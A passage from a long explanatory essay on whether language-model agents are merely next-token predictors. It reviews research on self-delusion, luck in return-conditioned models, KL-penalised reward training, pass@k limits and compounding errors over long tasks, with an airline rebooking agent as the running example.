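Asking for a win immediately improved the results from 3/8 to 2/3, even though the first card got worse. The prediction view explains that gain well, but it doesn't account for the rest of the improvement, which comes from games the agent played itself.

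Douglas and colleagues prove that retraining of this kind leads to an optimal policy under certain assumptions. The task must be a Markov decision process with a fixed starting state and a finite number of states, actions and steps. The reward must be 0 or 1, come only at the end, and depend only on the last state and action. The initial policy must give every action a nonzero probability in every state. Each round must also reproduce the successful play of the previous round exactly, which would take unlimited data and a model that fits it perfectly.

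If πₖ is the policy after k rounds, Bayes' rule gives

πₖ₊₁(a | s) ∝ πₖ(a | s) × P(success | s, a, following πₖ afterwards)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". At the last step nothing follows, so each action has a fixed chance of success, and every round multiplies the action's probability by that same number. If one action succeeds 80 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, the odds of the better one double each round. Once the last step is close to optimal, the chances of success at the step before it settle down too, and the argument works backwards to the first step.

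Every action must keep some probability, so the agent has to keep choosing some actions that the model rates as worse. In the card game, the first model gives heart a probability of 2/3. A harness that always took the most likely card would play a heart every time, and the new records would contain no games that began with a diamond. The agent would go on winning half its games no matter how often the model was retrained.

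The theorem also doesn't limit how long the process takes. With 30 cards instead of three, a random player would lay 30 diamonds about once in a billion games, and the model would give a first diamond a probability of about 1 in 270 million. Exact retraining would still double the odds each round and reach even odds after 28. But a real developer with a million recorded games would probably never see a diamond win, so the model would have no examples of one to learn from.

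Douglas and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). They asked it to win against an opponent that moved at random, then retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. They repeated this four times and averaged the results. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The divergence in the table measures how much the model's moves differ between when it is asked to win and when it isn't, and would be 0 for a fully coherent agent.

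| Model asked for a win | Score going first | Score going second | Divergence going first | Divergence going second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.7125 | 0.6150 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.8225 | 0.6775 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.8325 | 0.6825 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores rose, mostly in the first round, although the agent still lost about a sixth of the available points when it went first against a random opponent. The divergence fell and then rose, and for the first player it ended higher than it began. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees coherence only in the limit, but it means the experiment gives little evidence that lower incoherence caused the higher scores. Retraining on 10,000 relevant games could have helped in other ways, for example by giving the model more practice at the positions it actually reached.

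### Succeeding by luck

In the card game, the agent plays every card after the first perfectly, but it still starts with hearts because some games that start with hearts are won by chance. This is a general weakness of asking a model for a high score. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed how badly Decision Transformer can do when chance affects the outcome.

Their simplest example has one safe action and two gambles. The safe action always pays 1. One of the gambles also pays 1 half the time, but loses so heavily otherwise that it averages −2.5. If the recorded players chose among the three actions equally, the games that paid 1 contain two safe choices for every gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time, and its average return will be

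⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17

Selecting the games that paid 1 removes every game in which the gamble lost, so the gamble never loses in the remaining data. The model predicts those games perfectly, and Paster and colleagues conclude that it will choose wrongly regardless of its size or how much data it has.

An airline's log could have the same problem. Suppose some clerks cancel the old ticket before checking that the new flight has a free seat. This usually works, and the sessions with a score of 1 leave out the times it failed. An agent asked for a score of 1 will sometimes copy the habit and leave a passenger with no ticket.

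Paster and colleagues prove a condition for when asking for an outcome works. With unlimited data and a model that fits it, an agent can reliably reach an outcome if and only if, in the recorded data,

P(next state | history, outcome reached) = P(next state | history)

In other words, knowing that a session reached the outcome must add no information about how the environment responded along the way. A return that depends partly on luck breaks the condition. Environments without chance always satisfy it, because repeating the same actions gives the same result. Paster and colleagues point out that the problem is hidden in the usual tests, including Atari games and simulated robots, because they involve little or no chance. Decision Transformer's strong results came from those tests.

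Their own method, ESPER, changes the score that the model sees. A neural network sorts the recordings into groups, in such a way that knowing the group doesn't help to predict the environment's random responses. The program then replaces each recording's return with the average return of its group. In the gambling example, each group could hold all the games in which the player took the same action. The losing gambles then count against the winning ones, and a model asked for a return of 1 always takes the safe action. The researchers tested ESPER against Decision Transformer and CQL on three tasks with a maximum score of 1:

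| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, against an opponent that plays partly by chance | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER learns only from recordings, so these results count against the idea that a model must practise to tell skill from luck. Practice would also solve the gambling example, since the retraining rule reduces the share of gambles from 1/3 to 1/5 and then to 1/9. Relabelling may be better for a developer who has good logs but no safe way to let an agent practise. But it can't supply a missing storm notice, so it doesn't prevent self-delusion.

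### Predicting the environment instead of the expert

An agent can also use a model to predict what the environment will do and a separate rule to pick the best response. This avoids copying anyone's actions, so it might avoid the problems above. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) examines how well such an agent does when an opponent chooses the environment's moves.

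One measure of an agent's performance is regret, which is how much more per round it would have earned by using the best single action, chosen in hindsight, throughout. If the environment's moves come from the distribution the model has learned, an agent that always takes the best response has an expected regret of zero or less. This guarantee disappears when someone picks the moves to make the agent fail. Suppose a model predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s and always gives 1 a probability of one third, so the agent always guesses 0. An opponent who plays only 1s makes every guess wrong, whereas an agent that always guessed 1 would have been right every time. A customer-service agent faces a mild version of this problem once customers discover which stories get a fee waived.

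Mohri and colleagues found a repair that barely changes the predictions. A program tracks the agent's regret and, if the regret grows too large, switches to predicting from the frequencies seen so far, with some randomness in the choice of action. This switch almost never happens on data like the training data, so two models can make practically the same predictions there even though an opponent can exploit only one of them. A developer could not tell them apart by comparing their accuracy on ordinary logs.

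The repair assumes that the model can use the whole history. Mohri and colleagues prove that if the original and repaired models are both limited to the same fixed number of recent tokens, in some cases no repair can stay close to the original and keep regret low. Extending the context window by Δ tokens makes a repair possible, with regret that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√Δ.

They also trained a small transformer on sequences of 1,024 binary digits. To repair the model, they added sequences on which it had done badly and trained only on the part after things had gone wrong. The repaired model had vanishing regret on all eight kinds of test sequence. Its next-token probabilities differed from the original's by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.016 between two copies of the original that started from different random seeds. Both models learned by next-token prediction, but the choice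 of training sequences made one of them safe. This result therefore weakens the case for scale, but not for prediction as a training method.

Many developers train language-model agents to predict the environment's next response, hoping that better predictions will lead to better actions. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with training on text about what the agent needs to know before acting. In the second method, the model first lists claims about the environment and open questions. A program finds relevant examples in the recordings, and another language model uses them to correct the claims and answer the questions. The agent then trains on the resulting text.

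They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. After the extra training, each agent learned from 32 demonstrations, and the researchers then trained it on rewards. The table gives success rates for the smaller model, in per cent:

| Extra training | ALFWorld, demonstrations only | WebShop, demonstrations only | ALFWorld, after rewards | WebShop, after rewards |
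|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 4.2 | 74.0 | 59.4 |
| Predicting the next observation | 3.1 | 2.1 | 76.8 | 67.2 |
| Text about the decision | 24.7 | 10.7 | 83.1 | 73.4 |

Learning to predict observations made the agent worse until it had trained on rewards. The model may have had too few demonstrations to switch back from writing observations to writing actions. But predicting observations also had mixed effects in a broader test without rewards, raising success on science tasks from 70.2 to 79.8 per cent and lowering it on shopping tasks from 94.5 to 83.0 per cent. Training on text about the decision gave better results than no extra training in all four environments of that test.

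These experiments suggest that real agents, like the model that learned to predict lists of flights, can get better at predicting observations without choosing better actions. Supporters of the prediction view can reply that the successful method still trains the model to predict text. A 30-billion-parameter model wrote that text in the main experiments, but the method's advantage remained when the 7-billion-parameter agent wrote its own. All of the agents belong to one model family, and Cai and colleagues leave tests on other families to future work.

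### How far the argument reaches

Ortega and colleagues accept that conditioning on past actions causes self-delusion only when there is a hidden confounder, and that the effect is small when observations reveal most of what the expert knew. In many agent tasks, observations do reveal that much. A software agent can open the files that a human programmer would have read and run the same tests, so it has little need to treat its own choices as evidence.

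Defenders of prediction can add that training data often includes people's reasons. If clerks wrote "storm notice in force, fee waived" in the log, a model could learn that the notice explains the waiver. Such notes help only if the agent can check for notices itself. Otherwise it may learn to write the same note when no notice exists, and the delusion would then start in its reasoning rather than its action. The airline would do better to give the agent a tool that looks up current notices and to include those lookups in the logs.

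Retraining on the agent's own games is still next-token prediction, since the loss function is the same, but the data now comes from the model's own actions. The criticism applies only to scaling without such data. Developers already train commercial models on the models' own scored outputs, so the failures may be less common in the agents people use than in the models those agents started from.

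The experiments on self-delusion and incoherence use slot machines, a padlock and noughts and crosses, with models thousands of times smaller than those behind today's agents. Douglas and colleagues formally analyse self-delusion only for a hidden fact that applies at a single step, and they name full-scale language models as the next thing to test.

The closest test on larger models is in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), which gave Google's Gemma 2 models a text version of the slot-machine problem with ten buttons. To see whether past actions influenced the models regardless of reward, the paper showed them histories of random choices with the last action repeated up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model picked the most frequent button 96 per cent of the time, even when that button paid badly, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14 per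 cent of the time.

The smaller model behaved much like the deluded imitator, and Schmied and colleagues suggest that this habit comes from training on recorded text. But they wrote the histories themselves, so the repeated choices weren't the model's own, and simple copying would produce the same behaviour. The larger model's result seems to conflict with the claim that size doesn't help. Possibly, because internet text includes many people trying things without knowing the answer, a larger model might use the prompt to recognise that situation, in which a repeated choice is weak evidence that the option is good. The theory allows for this because it concerns information that the model cannot get, and here the prompt may have supplied that information.

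Size didn't make the models good at exploring. When choosing for itself over 50 steps, the 27-billion-parameter model tried only 65 per cent of the buttons when there were ten and 45 per cent when there were twenty, because it settled too early on whichever had given the highest reward so far. Training on rewards made the models explore more, but still not optimally. The models' written reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time, yet even after reasoning correctly they often took the action that had given the highest reward so far.

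*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) reports a similar gap in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. When an action didn't reflect information about the task, probes often found that information in the model's internal activity. In three example failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then moved into the wall. Self-delusion can't explain these errors, because the agent could see the whole grid at every step and the prompt included no past actions. A more accurate account of the grid wouldn't have prevented them either, since the model had already reported the wall correctly.

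## The case that training on outcomes makes the agent

An agent that correctly reports a wall and then walks into it already has the prediction it needs. On a third view, it lacks training in which walking into walls lowers its score. Proponents of this view accept that agents still produce tokens, but they say "next-token prediction" describes the format of an agent's output and the first stage of its training, and no longer its objective, because developers now also train models on the results of their actions.

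In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander credits the journalist Kelsey Piper with a version of this argument. She pointed out that besides next-token prediction, companies also use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a score that represents which of its answers people prefer. Her critics replied that these are extra layers on a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction.

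Alexander instead calls the emphasis on prediction "a confusion of levels". Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing arithmetic isn't thinking about reproduction. Similarly, prediction shaped the model's internal workings, which can take any form that predicts well. He cites Anthropic researchers who studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the model represents the relevant quantities as curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves.

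The argument that training on prediction leaves open what a model computes is a good answer to anyone who says that a model is "just" a predictor and therefore can't reason. But it doesn't show that training on outcomes makes the agent. If the argument is right, training on rewards also leaves open what a model computes, which is a reason for caution about the claim about outcomes too.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, criticises prediction for lacking a goal. "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them," he says in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, whereas a transcript records only what somebody did. Patel replies that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right, and training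 with rewards can then build on those successes. Sutton disagrees. He expects methods that start from human knowledge to lose to methods that learn from experience throughout. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

Sutton therefore supports the premise that prediction provides no goal, but he doubts that adding rewards to a language model is enough. Patel's position is closer to what developers do, and the mathematics of their training shows how much that training depends on what the model could already do.

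### Reward minus a penalty

A common objective for this training is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model that the developer started with. For a single choice among several actions, it is

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the policy before reward training, r(a) is the reward for action a, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of π(a) log(π(a) / π₀(a)) over all actions. Without the penalty, training could push the model toward odd text that happens to score well.

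The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form, which *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives as

π*(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(a) = β log(π*(a) / π₀(a)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

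Suppose seats sell so quickly that a booking made from an old list of flights always fails, while searching again first always leads to a successful booking. The clerks in the log searched again only 10 per cent of the time, and the model learned to do the same. With β = 0.25, the calculation is:

| Action | Old probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
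| Book from the old list | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Search again first | 0.1 | 1 | 54.6 | 5.46 | 0.86 |

The rewards reverse the agent's habit, but it still books from the old list 14 per cent of the time. Always searching again would earn the full reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.58, or 0.42. The policy in the table scores 0.46, so it does better on the training objective. With β = 1 the agent would search again only 23 per cent of the time, and with β = 0.1 it would do so more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A strong penalty can therefore make an agent unreliable even if the training works perfectly.

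The old probabilities matter just as much. If the model had searched again once in a million times, the same reward and penalty would raise that rate only to about 1 in 18,000. An action whose old probability was zero would stay at zero.

Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, measured how close real training comes to this kind of optimum. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model under six different harnesses, on simulated web tasks small enough that a program could compute the best policy exactly. Training reduced the distance between the model's action scores and the optimal ones by 69 to 90 per cent. The conditions were favourable, since each prompt listed every available action and each action took a single token.

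### Whether this is prediction again

Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, offer an interpretation that connects π* to prediction again. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by how well each possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the result. The formula for π* has the same form, with the old policy as the prior and the exponential of the reward in place of the fit to the evidence.

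In the booking example, imagine a reviewer who marks every session with a fresh search as good, and also marks 1.8 per cent of the others as good. (The 1.8 per cent is exp(−4), from the reward difference divided by β.) Among the sessions marked good, the clerk searched again in

0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.018) = 0.86

of them. A model that predicts what a clerk did in a session marked good would therefore have the same probabilities as the agent trained on rewards. Decision Transformer used a similar idea when it predicted actions from a desired return. Supporters of the prediction view can say that reward training is a way of computing this conditional prediction without filtering any logs.

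The equivalence is exact for one choice with a known reward, but chance in the environment complicates it. For tasks with several steps, Mu and colleagues replace the reward in the formula with an action's long-term value, which is the expected reward if the agent acts optimally afterwards, less the later penalties. Their formula gives a surprising result in the card game from the last section, where three diamonds always win and any game that starts with a heart wins half the time. A first heart has a value of 0.5. After a first diamond, random players lay the other two diamonds a quarter of the time, so with β = 0.25 its value is

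0.25 × log(¼ × exp(4) + ¾) = 0.67

Turning these values into probabilities, and comparing them with two ways of reweighting the random players' recorded games, gives:

| Method | Chance of a first diamond |
|---|---|
| Predict the first card of a winning game | 0.33 |
| Reweight whole recorded games by exp(r/β) | 0.34 |
| Maximise reward minus the KL penalty | 0.66 |

Reweighting whole games makes lucky wins more common, as if the agent could choose its luck as well as its cards. The objective instead averages over the luck and penalises only changes in the agent's own choices. One can still call the third policy a prediction, but of a player who appears in no record. The repeated retraining that Douglas and colleagues analysed also eventually leads to diamonds, but through a different process.

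Real training also departs from the theorem. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. The formal result probably doesn't hold for early stopping, though the paper still treats it as a guide to what happens in practice. The Bayesian reading is therefore best understood as a description of what training moves toward. It doesn't explain where the reward comes from, and in the airline example someone still has to decide that a failed booking scores 0.

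### Rewarding tokens and rewarding actions

The airline cares about commands, but training adjusts the probabilities of tokens. Mu and colleagues work out when adjusting token probabilities is equivalent to adjusting command probabilities. Suppose the model can write the search command with either the airports or the date first, and gives these versions probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04. The harness runs the same search either way, so the command has a total probability of 0.1. If both versions earn the same reward and lead to the same next state, training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. They rise to about 0.52 and 0.34, keeping their ratio of three to two, and add up to the 0.86 in the table above.

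Optimising complete strings of tokens is equivalent to optimising actions if all strings that carry out the same action have the same rewards and consequences. The equivalence does not hold if the reward depends on the wording, if longer outputs make later rewards count for less, or if the model makes further decisions partway through what the developer counts as one action.

Developers often break the first condition on purpose. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025), in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two grid games and deducted points for long responses, missing tags and extra text. The model learned a writing style as well as how to play. That style is useful when a program has to read the output, but part of the improvement then comes from better formatting.

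Their method also turns one score at the end of a game into a training weight for each of thousands of tokens. The model plays a group of games from the same starting position. A program subtracts the group's average reward from each game's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and applies the result to every token the model wrote in that game. For example, if two of eight rebooking sessions succeed, each token in the successful sessions gets a weight of about +1.73 and each token in the failed ones gets about −0.58. In the simple policy gradient, failures had no effect. A pointless search in a successful session gets the same +1.73 as the command that changed the booking. Training can separate the two only over many attempts, because pointless searches also occur in failed sessions.

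On Frozen Lake, in which the player crosses a grid while avoiding holes, the trained model beat an untrained model 24 times its size (72 billion parameters) by 50 per cent, which is evidence against relying on scaling alone. However, Dilkes and colleagues report that results varied a lot between training runs and that the improvement only sometimes carried over to changed versions of the games.

Mu and colleagues found a more worrying limit on what such training teaches. They took a model trained on web tasks and changed how the harness presented the same information, without changing what any action did or which action was best:

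| Presentation | States where the model's top choice changed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0% | 85.0% |
| Menu of actions shown as a list | 9.2% | 86.0% |
| Action codes in reverse order | 30.0% | 68.2% |
| Action codes shifted | 27.7% | 57.1% |
| Information fields in reverse order | 52.0% | 19.2% |

The order of the fields mattered because the model had learned to choose actions from text laid out in a particular way, rather than learning which web actions work however they are described. The model is small and its training was narrow, so larger ones may cope better. But the result supports part of the prediction view, since the agent remains a function from text to text even after training on rewards. An airline that rearranges its database records should therefore test its agent again.

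### New abilities or more frequent ones

If reward training only multiplies the probabilities of actions the model could already have taken, it may not create new abilities. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, because the score at a large k gives an idea of what the model can do at all.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied the test to models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models beat their base models (the same models before this training) when k was small, but lost to them when k was large. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and that training often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve.

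An invented example shows how the curves can cross. A base model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. Training raises the first figure to 95 per cent and lowers the second to zero. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 16 to 47.5 per cent, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 50 per cent.

At the optimum, π*, a correct answer becomes more likely on every problem where it had any probability to begin with, so pass@k can't fall. This loss must therefore come from the ways real training falls short of the optimum. For example, a model that never happens to solve the second problem in training gets no reward for it, while its probabilities shift to suit the first.

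The sceptical result is less discouraging for reliability than it sounds. An airline whose agent can already rebook a flight wants it to succeed more often, and Yue and colleagues found that kind of improvement.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the claim that training can't extend a model's abilities. It used repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, gave the model help from a teacher on those problems, and then trained it with rewards. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for models from three families. However, the teacher introduced the new reasoning and the rewards consolidated it, so the result supports combining the two methods more than using rewards alone.

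Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, compared rewards with imitation directly. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 200 questions. One copy imitated demonstrations that the researchers had built from the questions' known supporting facts. The other learned from rewards for correct answers. The questions required a search tool, and the hardest type needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of searching:

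| Problems | Base model | Imitation | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without the tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On sequential searches, the model trained on rewards solved five problems that the base model never solved, and never solved one that the base model did. Zhai and colleagues take this as proof that reinforcement learning expands an agent's abilities, but the numbers are too small to show it. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22 per cent of the time. In mathematics, which the training didn't cover, the trained model gained three problems and lost three. A problem that a model fails to solve in 64 attempts may also be difficult but still within its ability, since a model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each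 attempt has about an even chance of failing all 64.

The difference between training on rewards and training by imitation is more convincing. The reward-trained model solved nine sequential problems that the imitation-trained model missed, while the reverse happened only once. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 2 per cent of the time. However, the comparison used only 200 artificial demonstrations, so it is weak evidence about imitating millions of real sessions. With only a few attempts at each problem, the base model and the reward-trained model performed almost equally. Training on rewards may therefore have widened the range of problems the agent could sometimes solve without making each attempt more reliable, which is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics.

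Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that trained agents did better at every number of attempts measured, on four tests covering programming, tool calls, database queries and a grid game. To check whether the training had improved individual decisions, they sampled 16 next steps from each model at the same position and scored them, using automatic tests for the programs and exact calculations for the grid game.

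| Measure | Programming | Grid game |
|---|---|---|
| Positions where the trained model's steps were better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after an inserted error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Task success after the error, trained model | 38.5% | 51.3% |
| Task success after the error, base model | 22.9% | 38.6% |

On ordinary steps, the trained model did slightly worse on average than the base model. Its advantage came after mistakes and late in the task. When the researchers cut the number of turns, the overall advantage shrank, and on some tasks it reversed. The score for the grid game assumes perfect play from the next step onward, so it may undervalue a cautious route that suits a player who sometimes makes mistakes. That possible undervaluing doesn't explain the programming result, where the score came from tests of the code.

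An agent trained on logs of competent clerks would rarely learn how to recover from mistakes, because competent clerks rarely need to. This skill helps only if the mistake can be undone. An agent that searches on the wrong date can search again, but one that cancels a ticket for a full flight may not get the seat back. Zhu and colleagues raise the same concern about financial and database operations.

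They also suggest how training could produce new successes from steps the base model could already take. The base model gave the trained model's individual actions about the same probability as its own, but the trained model gave far more probability to whole successful trajectories. Suppose a task needs 20 particular steps. A model that takes each with probability 0.5 will complete the sequence about once in a million attempts, and a model that takes each with probability 0.95 will complete it 36 per cent of the time. The first model could already take every step, but no practical number of attempts would have shown that it could do the task.

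The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as an ability. Training can make the model take steps it already sometimes takes more often, and over a long task this can produce results the base model would almost never reach, but training can't easily produce a step the model never tries. A review of the field, *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), describes the base model's limits as "largely unbreached" and attributes this to the vast number of possible actions, the scarcity of rewards and training on the model's own attempts.

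### Better agents, worse predictors

In the booking example, training on outcomes improves the model's actions but worsens its predictions, which should not happen if acting well were the same as predicting well. The original model matched the clerks' frequencies, with an average log loss of 0.33 on their choices, and 10 per cent of its bookings succeeded. After reward training, 86 per cent succeed, but the loss rises to 1.78 because the agent no longer makes the clerks' mistake.

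*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect in language models. It compared how well Llama 2 and OLMo, and versions of them that had gone through RLHF, predicted nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers and news. The RLHF versions did worse on all nine, even on conversations with chat assistants, the text most like their own output. Further next-token training on each collection didn't close the gap.

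The RLHF models were very good at predicting text they had written. They gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. When asked the same question 100 times, they repeated long phrases in the same order, like the headings of an outline. Li and colleagues argue that an agent needs this predictability because it can carry out a long plan only if it can rely on what it will do later. On this account, a model loses some predictive ability when it gains the ability to act coherently.

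The evidence for a fundamental trade-off is weaker than the evidence for the effect. These models learned from ratings of their answers rather than from tasks with tools, and developers have since changed both their models and training. In principle, one model could do both jobs if its context made clear which was required. It would give the clerks' probabilities when asked to forecast a clerk and better ones when handling a booking. Li and colleagues showed that the old ability is hard to recover with some extra training, but they did not show that every model must lose it.

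### How much a reward can teach

Rewards contain much less information than text. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. For most of pre-training, he estimates, each new token provides about 3 bits that the model could not already predict. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit for a whole attempt, which is at most 0.0001 bits per token if the attempt takes 10,000 tokens. For longer agent tasks, he thinks a million tokens per attempt is a reasonable guess.

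These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord says the argument may be weaker than it first seems. One bit of information about whether a booking succeeded is worth more to an airline than many bits about the wording of a comment on a discussion board. Reinforcement learning has also produced clear improvements in mathematics and software engineering. Ord attributes these to its teaching a few skills in depth, whereas pre-training teaches many at once, and he therefore expects further progress to be narrower. The experiments above fit this so far. Training with a search tool did not change performance in mathematics in Zhai and colleagues' test, and rearranging a few fields was enough to make Mu and colleagues' web agent fail.

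Developers have disclosed too little to test the idea on commercial agents. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that reinforcement learning became "a new focus of scaling" in 2024, but Ord notes that the major laboratories don't usually publish the length of their training attempts. He had to work from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Its first version used about 12,000 tokens per problem in a mathematics competition, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. Those figures cover reasoning about single questions, not sessions with tools. Outsiders can't tell how much of an agent's skill came from rewards without knowing how many agent tasks the company used, what they were and how the company scored them.

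The shortage of information gets worse as an agent becomes more reliable. Ord points out that a pass-or-fail reward provides a full bit only when the agent succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 99 per cent, the average attempt provides about 0.08 bits, because the result is almost always the expected one. The developer needs to train on the rare failures, and at a million tokens per attempt, finding one would take about 100 million tokens.

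Scoring every step would provide more information than scoring only the final result, if the scores were right. Zhu and colleagues tried this in the grid game, where a program can calculate the exact value of each move, and the agent then performed well even with few turns. On tool calls, where no such calculation exists, methods that estimate the value of each step did about as well as rewarding the final result. Rebooking a flight is much more like the tool calls than the grid game. The airline can easily check whether the final booking is correct, but it would need an experienced clerk, or a very good model of one, to judge whether the third command in a session was wise.

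## Whether small errors must multiply over a long task

One bad command can spoil a rebooking, even if all the others were sensible. Longer tasks need more commands, so they have more chances to go wrong, and some researchers conclude that a system that writes one token at a time can't be dependable over a long task. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He argued that each new token has some chance of taking the text outside the set of reasonable answers. If these chances are independent, the probability that the text is still acceptable falls exponentially with its length. LeCun was explaining why chatbots make false statements, but the same reasoning applies to commands.

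### One formula for pessimists and optimists

Let p be the probability that a step is correct. Suppose that p is the same at every step, that each step succeeds or fails independently, and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. The probability of success after n steps is then

P(success) = pⁿ

To find the length of task that the agent completes with probability s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

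n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Chance that a step is correct | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Pessimists point to the first row, where an agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right fails at most tasks of 70 steps or more. Optimists compare the rows and note that an agent can handle tasks ten times as long if its accuracy rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent. When errors are rare, n is close to ln(1/s) / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the task length. If developers kept cutting the error rate by the same proportion every year, task length would grow exponentially. The formula can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't include how fast p improves.

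If each step succeeds independently with the same probability p, reliability is much harder to achieve than occasional success. Whatever the value of p, the tasks an agent completes half the time are 69 times as long as those it completes 99 per cent of the time. An airline using an agent with p = 0.999 could expect it to finish half of its 693-step tasks, but could expect 99 per cent success only on tasks of about 10 steps.

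The result also depends on what counts as a step, which for LeCun is a token. If each token were correct with probability 0.99, a 40-token command would be correct only 67 per cent of the time. If a model writes 1,000 tokens per session and succeeds in 75 per cent of sessions, the formula implies that it makes fewer than 3 fatal errors per 10,000 tokens. Success in long sessions therefore doesn't refute the formula, since a smaller error rate would also explain it. Testing the formula requires measuring success rates at several session lengths and checking whether a single p fits them all.

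### Errors that cluster and errors that heal

LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether real systems meet its conditions of a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery.

Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of the airline's fare types and errs on 2 per cent of steps on the other half. Its average error rate is 1 per cent, so the formula predicts success in 50 per cent of 69-step tasks and 0.1 per cent of 693-step tasks. The true figures are 62 and 50 per cent, because the agent never fails on the easy fares. Whenever p varies between tasks, applying the formula to the average p underestimates success on long tasks.

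Agents can also do worse than the formula predicts. If the chance of a mistake starts at 1 per cent and rises by 0.01 percentage points with each step, perhaps because the context gets longer and more confusing, the agent will complete only 39 per cent of 69-step tasks. Self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, does not change pⁿ, because under that formula an attempt has already failed at its first mistake. It matters when the agent can recover from mistakes, because it makes recovery harder.

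To model recovery, Miranda suggests a process with two states, on track and off track. Let e be the chance of leaving the track at each step and r the chance of returning to it. The probability of being on track after n steps is

r / (e + r) + e / (e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

With r = 0 this is the original formula. With any recovery at all, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first remains. For an error rate of 1 per cent, the probabilities are:

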